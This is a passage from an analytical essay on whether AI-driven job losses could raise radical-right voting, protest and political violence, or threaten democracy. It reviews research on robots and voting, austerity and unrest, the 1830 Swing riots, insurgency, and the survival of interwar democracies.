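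The fairest comparison is within the inflation study, where a banking crisis added about 1.6 points to the radical vote. This probably understates the full effect of a crisis, because the analysis holds growth constant and crises do some of their harm by causing recessions. The analysis also removes anything that affected all countries in the same year, which would include much of the reaction to the 2008 crisis.

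The table lists these results beside Algan and colleagues' unemployment estimates. The rows don't form a ranking, because a 1-point rise in unemployment, a 1% spending cut and a banking crisis differ in how common and severe they are.

| Cause | Effect on votes | Design | Likely relevance to AI job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment up 1 point | Populist parties +0.9 to 1.1 points; far right +0.2 to 0.4 | European regions over time (Algan and colleagues) | High, but output was falling and some governments were cutting |
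| Banking crisis | Far right up about 30% on its earlier vote | 20 countries, 1919–2014 (Funke and colleagues) | Low, unless the AI investment boom ends in bank losses |
| Recession without a banking crisis | Far right up about 8%, but 22% between the wars | Same study | Moderate; banks stay sound, but output falls |
| Regional spending cut of 1% | Extreme parties about +3 points | 124 European regions, with an instrument (Gabriel and colleagues) | High if lost tax revenue leads to cuts |
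| Welfare cuts in Britain, average district | UKIP +3.6 to 11.6 points | Districts before and after the cuts (Fetzer) | High if governments cut benefits as AI displaces workers |
| Inflation surprise of 10 points | Extremist and populist parties +1.7 points; +2.8 if real wages are weak, +1.3 if they keep up | 365 elections in 18 countries (Federle and colleagues) | Low if AI makes goods cheaper |
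| Falling real wages | Republican gains | US counties, 2021–2024 (Riaño and Trebbi) | High, since AI could cut pay without raising unemployment |

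## How workers vote when machines threaten their jobs

Most voters in these studies were going through a slump, a round of cuts or a jump in prices. AI could take jobs without any of those. The closest precedent is the industrial robot, which factories bought in good years and bad.

Employment and wages fell in American areas that adopted more robots. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs, and existing workers mostly stayed on while firms hired fewer young people. Gallego and Kurer (2022) review these findings alongside research on voting in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. They conclude that people who lose out to new technology turn away from established parties, most often toward the populist right, but that this group has so far been fairly small.

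### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

The job someone holds today is a poor guide to whether robots have harmed them. A man who once welded car doors may now drive a delivery van, and his son may never have found factory work. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated what work each person would probably have done before robots spread, using older records of who did which jobs in the region and the person's own characteristics, such as education. They then scored those likely jobs by how easily a machine could do them, and multiplied that score by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country.

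Suppose half of the men without a degree in a region used to work on assembly lines, which score 0.8, and the other half did jobs that score 0.2. A man without a degree there gets 0.5. If only a tenth of women with degrees worked on assembly lines and the rest did jobs that score 0.2, a woman with a degree gets 0.26. When the pace of robot adoption doubles, both figures double, and the gap between them grows from 0.24 to 0.48. The method also counts people whom firms never hired. This makes it useful for thinking about AI, because the clearest losses so far are among young people who were never hired.

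The study covers 13 countries between the late 1990s and 2016. People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. That gap is large relative to the radical right's average of about 5% in the sample. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

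An earlier working paper by Anelli and colleagues used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, so that a government's own industrial policy could not explain the result. But the instrument addresses only the pace of adoption. The exposure score also depends on education and other personal traits, which affect voting for reasons unrelated to robots, so the reliability of the result depends heavily on how well the analysis separates those effects from the effect of robots. The 2008 crisis, which fell within the study period, may also have affected voting.

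The link between exposure to automation and support for the radical right held after controlling for nativism and feelings of lost status. If automation makes people more hostile to immigrants, those controls remove part of its real effect. According to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that the reaction took a right-wing form partly because labor unions had declined, but he and his colleagues had not yet tested this.

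### Robots and the 2016 US election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) examined whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency. They measured exposure to robots in 722 local labor markets by weighting each industry's national increase in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015 by its share of local jobs. They compared this exposure with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The US economy was growing in those years, so a national slump can't explain their results.

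The Republican gain was 1.3 percentage points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. Controls for education, ethnicity, manufacturing, Chinese imports and statewide swings reduce the difference to about 0.4 points. With an instrument based on each area's mix of industries in 1980, the difference is about 0.9 points. This instrument rules out recent local shocks as the explanation, but towns that already depended on heavy industry in 1980 may have had other reasons to turn to Trump. Another instrument, based on robot adoption in Europe, produced much larger estimates, but it was too weak to be informative with all the controls included.

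The Republican share rose by 5.9 points in the average county, and by these estimates, robots account for between 0.4 and 1.1 of those points. Frey and colleagues nevertheless calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure to robots had not increased. This is possible because Trump won each of those states by less than 1 point, and moving 0.45% of voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 0.9 points. Many other small influences could also have decided an election this close.

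The result is weak evidence for premise 2, because voters may simply have been punishing the party in the White House. Robot studies also mostly cover the car industry. Gallego and Kurer note that car makers use more than 70% of the robots in the standard data, and that car workers are often unionized and live close together. Few of the office workers AI threatens are in that position.

### Workers who keep their jobs but lose status

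Fear of losing a job and actually losing it seem to affect voters differently. Kurer (2020), whose results Gallego and Kurer summarize, followed routine workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over several years. Routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, do tasks with explicit rules that a computer can also follow. Workers who kept their threatened jobs were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populist parties, while those who became unemployed tended to stop voting.

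In a study of Western Europe, Im and colleagues (2019) found that among people who were just about managing on their income, those in automatable jobs were more likely to support right-wing populists. They found no such link among people who were already struggling to get by.

A likely explanation is loss of status. An insurance clerk may earn about as much as ten years ago while the office shrinks, promotions become rare and better-educated newcomers move ahead. The clerk has lost status without becoming poor, and could lose more. According to one theory in the review, people whose occupation no longer earns them respect take more pride in their nationality, which makes nationalist parties more attractive to them.

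If this is right, a decade of stalled careers could help the radical right more than a wave of layoffs would, and the unemployment rate would be the wrong warning sign. It would also help explain how unemployment can raise a region's populist vote even though many of the unemployed do not vote.

Gingrich (2019) found that workers in routine jobs were more likely than other workers to vote for the populist right, but also more likely to vote for the mainstream left.

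### The winners

New technology also raises many people's pay, and this affects their votes. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, uses surveys that followed the same British workers between 1997 and 2017. It compares each worker's politics in years when their industry had more computers and software per worker with their politics in other years. Comparing people with themselves keeps lasting differences between them, such as a conservative upbringing, from skewing the results.

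Each extra £1,000 of this equipment per worker raised graduates' take-home pay by £0.40 an hour and lowered the pay of workers without qualifications by £0.16. Graduates became 1.5 points more likely to support the party in government, 0.6 points more likely to support the Conservatives and 0.6 points more likely to vote at all. Support for the UK Independence Party seemed to rise among workers with no qualifications, but they made up only about 4% of the sample and the estimate is very imprecise.

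Gallego and colleagues classify about 61% of workers as winners, including some who faced a slightly higher risk of unemployment, and about 20% as clear losers. Their voting results cover only people who were still working, so they leave out some of the worst-affected. Still, if winners outnumber losers by three to one, technology can strengthen established parties overall while pushing a minority toward the extremes. Similarly, German regions that adopted more robots and computers gained enough service and professional jobs to offset the lost routine ones, and people in those growing occupations tend to favor progressive parties over populist ones.

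AI may not produce the same balance, because it can do the work of graduates, who gained most from computers. Reversing the British estimates would probably understate the damage to governing parties, since psychologists have found that people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size.

### How blame moves from machines to immigrants

Imagine a packer at a food plant that installs a robot arm. Nobody is fired, but the plant stops replacing people who retire, and the packer's hours and pay shrink. Around the same time, the plant loses a contract to a foreign rival and an agency sends immigrants to work the night shift. The packer has three possible explanations for the smaller paycheck and no way of knowing how much each contributed. (The weavers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s had no such doubts.)

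Gallego and Kurer explain why workers are likely to blame immigration or trade, rather than automation, for threats to their jobs. Automation is usually gradual, so it draws less attention than a trade deal or the arrival of refugees. Workers also find it painful to admit that a machine does their job better, and easier to resent other people. Immigration and trade have simple remedies in border controls and tariffs, whereas the usual remedy for automation is retraining, which takes workers time and effort. Populist parties then blame immigration and trade because doing so wins them votes, and hardly any party campaigns against robots.

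So the packer votes for a party that promises to cut immigration. Even if the party wins and keeps its promise, the robot arm remains and the packer's pay doesn't recover, so the party can campaign on the same grievance at the next election.

The fullest evidence for this account comes from Wu (2021), which the review also summarizes. Workers at higher risk of automation felt less secure in their jobs and were more likely to oppose free trade and immigration, but their views on technology spending were no different from other people's. This correlation does not prove that the workers were mistaken. Factory jobs that are easy to automate are often also easy to move abroad, so some of these workers had good reason to worry about trade.

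In an experiment by Rodrik and Di Tella (2020), people who heard about workers losing their jobs to new technology became more supportive of protection against imports. These participants knew that technology was the cause, so they may have seen tariffs as a good way to help any struggling worker. If so, correcting mistaken beliefs about the cause would not change many votes. In another experiment, by Zhang (2019), information about the risk of automation did not change people's views on trade or immigration.

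Research is just as divided on whether threatened workers want more redistribution. Some studies find that they support unemployment benefits or redistribution more than other workers do, and others find no difference. The evidence on how these workers vote is more consistent than the evidence on which policies they want.

### Whether voters blame AI directly

AI is more visible to the public than factory robots are, because many people have used a chatbot and some companies cite AI when they announce layoffs.

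Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who answered without first reading a political message, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

Other participants first read a statement by an invented politician. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Overall, though, the statements made participants less willing to sign a petition, by about 3 points when the statement was optimistic or balanced. The statements also narrowed disagreement, because they most influenced people who had started with the opposite view. This may help explain why politicians who look for divisive issues had not taken up this one.

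Battiston and colleagues also describe two studies by other researchers. In one, workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution, so at least some people want policies aimed at the technology once they see it at work. In the other, automation and AI did less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers. Voters can apparently see AI as the threat to their jobs without rewarding a politician who offers to address it.

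Parties have so far given workers little to choose from on AI and jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that connected AI with work rose only from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Among speeches that took a clear view, around nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to workers, compared with about a third from the radical right. At least 80% of those radical-right speeches presented AI as an opportunity, much like speeches from mainstream conservatives.

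Radical-right parties, which gained most from earlier automation, are therefore not campaigning against AI. If they keep this position, they can benefit from AI job losses only indirectly, by blaming immigrants or elites. The radical left could then appeal more directly to voters hurt by those losses. Chueri and Törnberg warn that visible job losses could quickly change the parties' positions, and their data end before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

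### Fear of AI, trust and party choice

Believing that AI will destroy jobs may weaken support for democracy before many jobs are lost. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy, even after controlling for political views and background.

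The survey can't show whether workers' job fears or their distrust of government came first. People who distrust their government may expect it to handle AI badly and fear for their jobs as a result. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, cites earlier research in which people who trusted their government were less anxious about AI. The order is also unclear in Jacobs's survey in *What is Work For?* (2026), in which workers who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to see the political system as rigged.

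Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 1,200 people in each country. Participants who read that AI replaces workers reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in decisions about AI than those who read that it creates jobs. The message caused the difference, but because each experiment compared these two messages with each other, some of the gap may come from the job-creation message raising trust. Answers given minutes after reading a text also don't show how people will feel at the next election. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests that governments could change these beliefs by stressing that voters can shape how AI affects work.

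*Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) uses a survey of about 23,000 people in 27 countries, conducted in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The survey asked people whether technology was likely to replace their job within five years and how they would vote. About a third of both graduates and non-graduates expected to be replaced. Graduates who expected this were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support the populist right. They were also about 2 points less likely to support the left, though that difference could be due to chance. Non-graduates who expected to be replaced were slightly less likely than other non-graduates to support the populist right, but that difference could also be due to chance.

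This last result doesn't fit well with the robot studies, in which less educated workers moved right. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Someone can work in a highly exposed job without worrying about it, or worry in a safe job.

| Study | What it measured about work | What it measured about politics |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Robots in an area's industries | Actual votes, by county |
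| Anelli and colleagues | Estimated personal exposure to robots | Votes people reported |
| Kurer (2020) | Keeping or losing a routine job | Votes and abstention people reported |
| Gallego and colleagues | Computers and software in a person's industry | Party support and turnout people reported |
| Knotz | Expecting to lose a job to technology | How people intended to vote |
| Granulo and colleagues | Beliefs and messages about AI and jobs | Trust in democracy and willingness to get involved |
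| Battiston and colleagues | Messages about AI and automation | Policy demands and petitions |

None of these studies connects measured job losses from generative AI to actual votes. The best evidence on votes comes from studies of robots and computers, while studies of AI mostly record what people think or plan to do, which can differ greatly from what they actually do. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when given the link.

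### Whether professionals would react like factory workers

Knotz's estimate implies a small effect on elections, even if fear of replacement causes the shift. Suppose graduates cast 40% of the votes. If a third of them fear replacement and this makes them 3 points more likely to vote for the populist right, its national vote share rises by 0.4 points (0.40 × 0.33 × 3). If every graduate feared replacement, the gain would be 1.2 points. Graduates' support for these parties is low to begin with, partly because they tend to hold more liberal views on immigration and other social questions.

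Actual losses could have a larger effect than fear did in 2022. A lawyer or programmer has more status to lose than a packer, and if status drives the reaction, professionals who end up in lower-status jobs might react more strongly than factory workers did, as might their children. Gallego and Kurer ask what happens to young people who cannot enter the secure middle-class careers their parents had. Graduates whom firms are not hiring today are in a similar position.

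Professionals may also be less likely to stop voting when they lose their jobs. The unemployed routine workers in Kurer's study tended to abstain, which limited their influence on election results. In Britain, people of higher social standing vote more than others, and the gap has grown. If laid-off professionals keep voting, their anger will affect results more, but no study has yet followed enough of them to find out whether they do.

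That anger need not become votes for an extremist party. Routine workers turned to outsiders after decades in which governments of the left and right failed to stop their decline and people like them almost disappeared from parliaments. Professionals are much better represented there. An established party has more reason to act when the people losing work resemble its own members, and laid-off professionals who get a response may see little need for a new party.

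## Unemployment, protest and political violence

Premise 2 also covers unrest, and people who have stopped voting can still march or riot. Unemployment could increase one kind of unrest and have no effect on another, because the kinds differ in the risk and organization they involve. A demonstration takes an afternoon and is legal in a democracy. Rioters risk prison but need little planning. Organized political violence requires weapons and secrecy, though sometimes only a handful of people. A civil war requires an armed group that can survive a government's efforts to destroy it.

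### Reasons to rebel and reasons to stay at home

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) sets out and tests the opportunity-cost theory, which holds that people without jobs have less to lose by fighting. Suppose 1,000 men would consider joining a rebellion, but each would rather work if the wage were high enough. If 100 of them want more than $10 a day, there will be 100 rebels when the wage is $10. If the wage drops to $8 and another 50 men want more than that, there will be 150. A second theory is that hardship makes people angry, so they join a rebellion or protect those who do. Both theories predict more violence where unemployment is higher.

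A third possibility is that joblessness makes people apathetic. Austrian socialists were debating this in 1931, when young sociologists went to Marienthal, a small town near Vienna whose only factory had closed the year before. According to Marcus in *Austria*, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer had suggested studying the town to find out whether long unemployment bred apathy or a revolutionary spirit. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported resignation, idleness and less interest in politics in *Marienthal*. They classed 69% of families as resigned, 23% as unbroken and 8% as broken, according to a summary by Oeser. Few people read newspapers, and 88 of 100 men no longer carried a watch.

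Marienthal was one town, and almost three-quarters of its people depended on government support, which may have made them less angry. The researchers recorded no collective protest, but that doesn't prove there was none. In the United States, the unemployed organized during the Depression and often won immediate help from local authorities. Still, their movement had perhaps 100,000 active members in 1933, less than 1% of the people out of work.

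People who have just lost their jobs may be angry and protest, but the same people may become apathetic two years later. That would fit the evidence from Europe after 2008, where votes responded more to increases in unemployment than to its level.

### Protest in Europe since 1919

Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted unrest in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008, using a database drawn from New York Times articles. They added up five kinds of event:

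- peaceful demonstrations against the government by at least 100 people
- riots involving more than 100 people
- general strikes by at least 1,000 workers, aimed at the national government
- assassinations of politicians or senior officials, and attempts
- coups and armed uprisings, and attempts

The average country had 1.5 events a year. Italy had the most, with 38 in 1947. The measure is crude because a march of 100 people counts as much as a march of a million or a coup.

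Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 unrest events in years when government spending rose, 2.7 when it fell by more than 3% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output), and about 4 when it fell by 5% or more. Smaller cuts made no visible difference. But cuts of 5% in one year are rare and often come at the end of a war. In an earlier version of the study, Ponticelli and Voth report that the two largest cuts were in Poland in 1982, when the country was under martial law, and in Finland in 1947. People had other reasons for unrest in those years.

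The researchers then used country and year fixed effects, and controlled for growth, population, the political system and the previous year's unrest. A spending cut of 2.5% of GDP was now associated with 0.16 more events a year per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.72. In a country of 10 million, that is about one extra event every six years. Most of the extra events were demonstrations, riots and general strikes. The association held mainly in full democracies, perhaps because other governments suppress protest or keep it out of the news.

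Ponticelli and Voth also used neighboring countries' past spending decisions as an instrument, since governments tend to copy their neighbors. This produced an estimate of 1.7 extra events, ten times the ordinary estimate. They suggest that the ordinary estimate is too low because governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest. A gap that wide could also arise because neighboring countries share problems that cause both cuts and unrest.

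#### What remains for unemployment

Comparable unemployment figures exist only from 1970. For the years since then, Ponticelli and Voth found no significant link between changes in unemployment and unrest after controlling for growth and spending. This test is unusually relevant to AI because holding growth constant comes close to isolating the effect of losing jobs without losing output.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.008 more events per 10 million people, which is almost nothing, but the margin of error runs from about −0.15 to +0.16. A spending cut of 1% of GDP added 0.11, which is within that range, so the data can't rule out that a percentage point of unemployment matters more than a spending cut of that size.

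Unemployment may also matter more for riots than for unrest in general. Ponticelli and Voth cite research by DiPasquale and Glaeser, which found that unemployment strongly predicted American race riots in the 1960s and early 1990s, while poverty was relatively unimportant.

#### Approval, strikes and government crises

Heimberger and Matzner (2026), in *Fiscal consolidation and political instability*, studied austerity, which they call fiscal consolidation, in 17 rich democracies between 1980 and 2020. As an instrument, they used an International Monetary Fund record of measures that governments took to reduce deficits rather than in response to the state of the economy. A consolidation worth 1% of GDP lowered the government's approval rating by about 1.6 percentage points after a year. It also made the following events more likely.

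| Event | Share of years with at least one | Change after a consolidation of 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Major government crisis | 19% | +17.4 points, a year later |
| General strike | 17% | +7.8 points, a year later |
| Anti-government demonstration | 41% | +7.5 points, in the same year |

All of these effects faded within a few years.

Heimberger and Matzner then controlled for growth and unemployment after each consolidation. Most of the estimated fall in approval disappeared, so voters seem to have been reacting to the weaker economy. The effects on crises, strikes and demonstrations shrank only modestly. Protest may depend more on who bears the cost of a measure and how visible it is. If so, AI layoffs might make a government unpopular without leading many people to protest, unless protesters can point to a decision the government made.

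Heimberger and Matzner found that a consolidation raised the probability of a government crisis by 22 percentage points in weak economies and had no detectable effect in stronger ones. They judged an economy's strength by its output, so a country where AI raised both output and unemployment would count as strong. Nobody knows whether the finding for strong economies would hold in such a country.

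Some of the underlying records look wrong. They list a major government crisis and a general strike in West Germany every year from 1980 to 1989, although Helmut Kohl governed without interruption from 1982. These apparent errors probably don't explain the main results, which are broadly similar when the researchers leave out data from before 2000.

### The threshing-machine riots of 1830

The best direct test of whether labor-saving machines cause unrest comes from rural England. Farm workers there used to spend the winter threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks by hand, which earned them up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. In August 1830 the Captain Swing riots broke out in Kent and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on authorities. The army put the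 riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines by searching farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Among 9,674 parishes, 26.1% of those with a machine had a riot, compared with 13.6% of those without. Rioters could break machines only where there were some, which explains part of the difference. But they attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830, so most incidents must have taken other forms.

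Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or bought them in places that were restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had not had more unrest than other parishes in earlier decades.

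With this method, each extra machine led to more than six additional riots, compared with about 0.4 in the ordinary estimate. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to missing data. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one, so the ordinary estimate compares parishes that advertised machines with many others that also had them. The larger figure could still be too high if wheat-growing parishes differed in some other way that affected rioting in 1830. The evidence that the machines caused riots is much stronger than the evidence on how many they caused.

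A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. Machines had a weaker effect where workers had alternatives. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong near manufacturing towns as elsewhere. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, on which laborers had often kept a cow or a few sheep.

The riots are strong evidence that technological unemployment can cause unrest even when output does not fall, since the machines made farms more productive. Winter unemployment was only about 2 percentage points higher where the machines had spread, so a small rise in unemployment can accompany serious unrest if many people who still have work lose much of their income.

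Caprettini and Voth point out that the machines hit the largest group of workers in most counties at once and created no new skilled jobs. More recent technologies have usually displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, and more gradually. Caprettini and Voth say unrest from technological unemployment has been rare so far but will not necessarily stay rare. Farm laborers in 1830 also had no vote, so they had fewer peaceful ways to object than office workers have today.

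The riots may have helped to extend democracy, contrary to premise 3. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Aidt and Franck, who connect the riots to the parliamentary reform of 1832, which gave more people the vote.

### Unemployment and insurgency

Governments have spent heavily on creating jobs in war zones, on the theory that young men with work won't fight. Berman and colleagues tested this in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines by comparing unemployment with insurgent attacks in the same districts or provinces over time. Higher unemployment was associated with fewer attacks on government and allied forces, but had no significant link with attacks that killed civilians.

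This doesn't mean that joblessness makes people peaceful. Checkpoints and blast walls can stop attacks but also keep goods from reaching market, which raises unemployment. When families are poor, an army can also buy more information about insurgents with the same money. Or insurgents may fight hardest over prosperous areas because there is more to seize. Berman and colleagues found some support for the first two explanations but couldn't settle the matter. It is striking that unemployment and attacks did not rise together, since violence also destroys jobs.

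Other conflicts fit the opportunity-cost theory better. In rural Colombia, violence fell when crop prices rose, and in Brazil the rural poor invaded more large estates after economic shocks. Across countries, civil war is more likely where average income is low. But Palestinian suicide attacks were less common when unemployment was higher, which matches the results from Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines.

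These findings provide little evidence about the countries where the leading AI companies are based, which are rich and have no active insurgency. But they show that higher unemployment doesn't reliably lead to more violence, even where armed groups are recruiting.

### Educated people without suitable work

Bales's account of instability depends on frustrated would-be elites, who may have jobs, such as a graduate working in a bar. After the Arab uprisings that began in 2010, the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor found that protest was more likely where people had become better educated but the economy did not offer them opportunities to match. Their finding doesn't show that disappointed graduates turn to violence.

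A research review published by the Social Science Research Council lists four preconditions of political violence: polarized identities, a political group's perceived loss of status, violent rhetoric from politicians, and widespread misinformation. Unemployment is not among them. The loss of status it describes is a group's, and graduates who lose work to AI may not see themselves as a group.

### AI and political violence

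In May 2026, Wilkins asked in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* whether the public would "explode into violence". The article drew on *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Veilleux-Lepage argues that researchers have studied how terrorists might use AI but neglected how AI might create the conditions for political violence.

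*Beyond Misuse* describes grievances over jobs, concentrated wealth, and data centers' use of power and water, as well as anger at surveillance and weak regulation, fear of human extinction, and personal harm from chatbots. Veilleux-Lepage expects these grievances to build up faster than laws and welfare systems can respond, leading people to conclude that peaceful complaint is useless.

The article proposes a framework but does not test it. It draws on violent cases such as the Luddites, who broke textile machines, and Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to scientists and executives. A fair test would also include technologies that put people out of work without provoking violence. Several of the examples, including Kaczynski and the animal-rights militants, had nothing to do with unemployment.

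Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances while only a handful have allegedly acted on them, and argues that grievance is necessary for violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but a condition so many people meet does little to help predict who will attack or how often.

The article's central idea is an "accountability gap". When an algorithm denies a benefit or makes a job unnecessary, it may be impossible to name a person who made the decision. Veilleux-Lepage also argues that people are more likely to mobilize when they have someone to blame. Together, these points suggest that AI should produce less violence. The article responds that people redirect their anger toward executives, local officials and data centers. This may well happen, but the theory is hard to disprove because it predicts violence whether or not there is an obvious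 person to blame.

On April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Investigators reported finding a list of AI executives' addresses, along with writings that warned of human extinction. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* mentions an Italian influencer arrested over an alleged plot against technology targets and two attackers at a San Diego mosque who cited "AI slop" among their motives.

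These accounts report concerns about extinction and data centers, and a general hostility to technology, but none gives job loss as a motive. Each case involved one or two known suspects or an unidentified gunman. The rioters of 1830, by contrast, were rural workers and craftsmen who acted in crowds, in places where machines had taken their winter work.

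## When democracies break down in economic crises

Premise 3, that extremist votes and unrest weaken democratic government, depends largely on what people outside the extremist parties do. The riots of 1830 did not bring down the British government, and extremist votes alone don't end a democracy. Under proportional representation, a party with 20% of the vote gets about 20% of the seats, so it needs other parties' help to govern. To end democracy once in office, its leaders need police and soldiers who will carry out unlawful orders, and judges who will permit those orders or whom they can safely ignore.

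### Austria and Belgium in the 1930s

Austria and Belgium both had mass unemployment, and *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* lists them among the countries where the extreme right gained substantially after 1929. Democracy ended in Austria within a few years but survived in Belgium until the German invasion of 1940.

In Austria's 1930 election, the political wing of a right-wing militia won about 6% of the vote and 8 of 165 seats. Engelbert Dollfuss, a conservative who became chancellor in 1932, needed the militia's eight deputies for a majority of one. The Austrian Nazis had won about 3% of the vote and no seats in 1930, but they were now surging in regional elections, so a new national election would probably have cost him that majority.

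In March 1933 the three presiding officers of Austria's parliament resigned during a dispute over a vote. Chancellor Dollfuss declared that parliament had shut itself down, and police stopped the deputies from meeting again. He then ruled by decree under a law from the First World War. Judges close to the government resigned from the constitutional court, and the government decreed that the court could not sit without them. In February 1934 the army helped crush an uprising by the Social Democrats' militia, and the government banned their party.

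In Belgium's 1936 election, an authoritarian movement called Rex won 11.5% of the vote and 21 of 202 seats. Rex, the Flemish nationalists and the Communists, who all opposed the existing system, together held more than a fifth of parliament. The Catholics, Socialists and Liberals responded by governing together. When Rex's leader, Léon Degrelle, forced a by-election in Brussels in 1937, the prime minister ran against him and the other parties fielded no candidates. Degrelle lost by about 76% to 19%, and in 1939 Rex won about 4% of the national vote.

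The far right had more seats in Belgium, where democracy survived, than in Austria, where it didn't. In Austria a mainstream politician ended democracy with the help of a small extremist party, partly because he feared a larger one. The comparison doesn't prove that cooperation between the Belgian parties saved democracy, because the countries differed in other ways. Austria had lost the First World War, its parties had private armies, and the German Nazis wanted to annex the whole country, as they did in 1938. Belgium's economy was already recovering by 1936.

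Some governments restricted democracy to defend it. A Finnish law of January 1930 let the government dissolve associations that promoted illegal or immoral activity, which it used against all Communist groups. A second law, in November, barred Communists from parliament. Finland remained a democracy but excluded a large party. Dollfuss also banned the Nazis and the Communists in Austria, where democracy broke down, so a ban on extremists can occur whether democracy survives or not.

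### Long slumps and young democracies

*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* covers 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. It tracks the vote for parties that wanted to replace the system of government, not just the government in office. Their average vote share rose from under 4% in the last election before the Depression to almost 11% in their best election afterwards. Using each party's best result makes the rise look larger than it typically was, and even 11% is far from a majority.

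The far right won more votes when output had fallen over the previous three years, and this result held with controls for electoral rules, urbanization and the period. Growth over only the previous one or two years had no reliable effect. Communists did not measurably gain from falling output.

Slower growth had a modest effect on the far-right vote on average. Where a far-right party already had votes, a fall of about 13 percentage points in three-year growth was associated with a 1.75-point increase in its vote share. Germany's three-year growth fell from 18% in 1928 to -16% in 1932. At the average rate, that would have added 4.7 points to the far-right vote. The actual rise was 40 points, or 19 if two older nationalist parties are counted as far right throughout.

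In countries that had been democracies before 1914, the far-right vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points after 1929. In the study's model, the link between falling output and far-right voting was about 86% weaker in these countries than in the others. A fall in output as deep as Germany's would have added 7.8 points to the far-right vote in the other countries.

One explanation is that regular elections teach even the losers to accept the result. But many of the older democracies were also rich, and few had lost the First World War. The far-right vote rose by more than 8 percentage points in defeated countries and by 2.5 points elsewhere. Some of the apparent effect of democratic experience may therefore be due to wealth or to not having lost the war. However, democratic experience was the only national characteristic that still changed the effect of growth when the researchers left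 out Germany.

Higher electoral thresholds clearly reduced the number of seats extremists won for a given share of the vote. With a 5% threshold, a party with 4% of the vote gets no seats in parliament, whereas without one it would get about 4 in 100. Higher thresholds may also have reduced the extremist vote by discouraging people from backing parties that could not get in, but that result disappeared in estimates that controlled for the period. After 1929, the far-right vote rose by 7.5 percentage points where fascists already had seats and by 1.3 points where they had none. Having seats may have helped these parties campaign, or they may have won seats earlier because they were already stronger.

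These results are about votes rather than the breakdown of democracy, which Agnes Cornell, Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning have studied directly in the interwar period. They argue that countries with longer democratic experience and strong civil societies (associations such as unions, churches and clubs) withstood the Depression, while newer democracies did not. Several democracies, including those of Italy, Poland and Portugal, also fell before the Depression began. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, whom *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* cites as a dissenter, concludes that poor economic performance does not consistently predict democracy's decline.

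### Rich democracies and unequal ones

The best-known research on income and democratic survival, by Adam Przeworski and his coauthors, covers 1950 to 1990. In the poorest democracies, the chance of collapse was about 22% in the year after income per person fell, compared with 8% after it rose. But no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975, even when its economy was shrinking.

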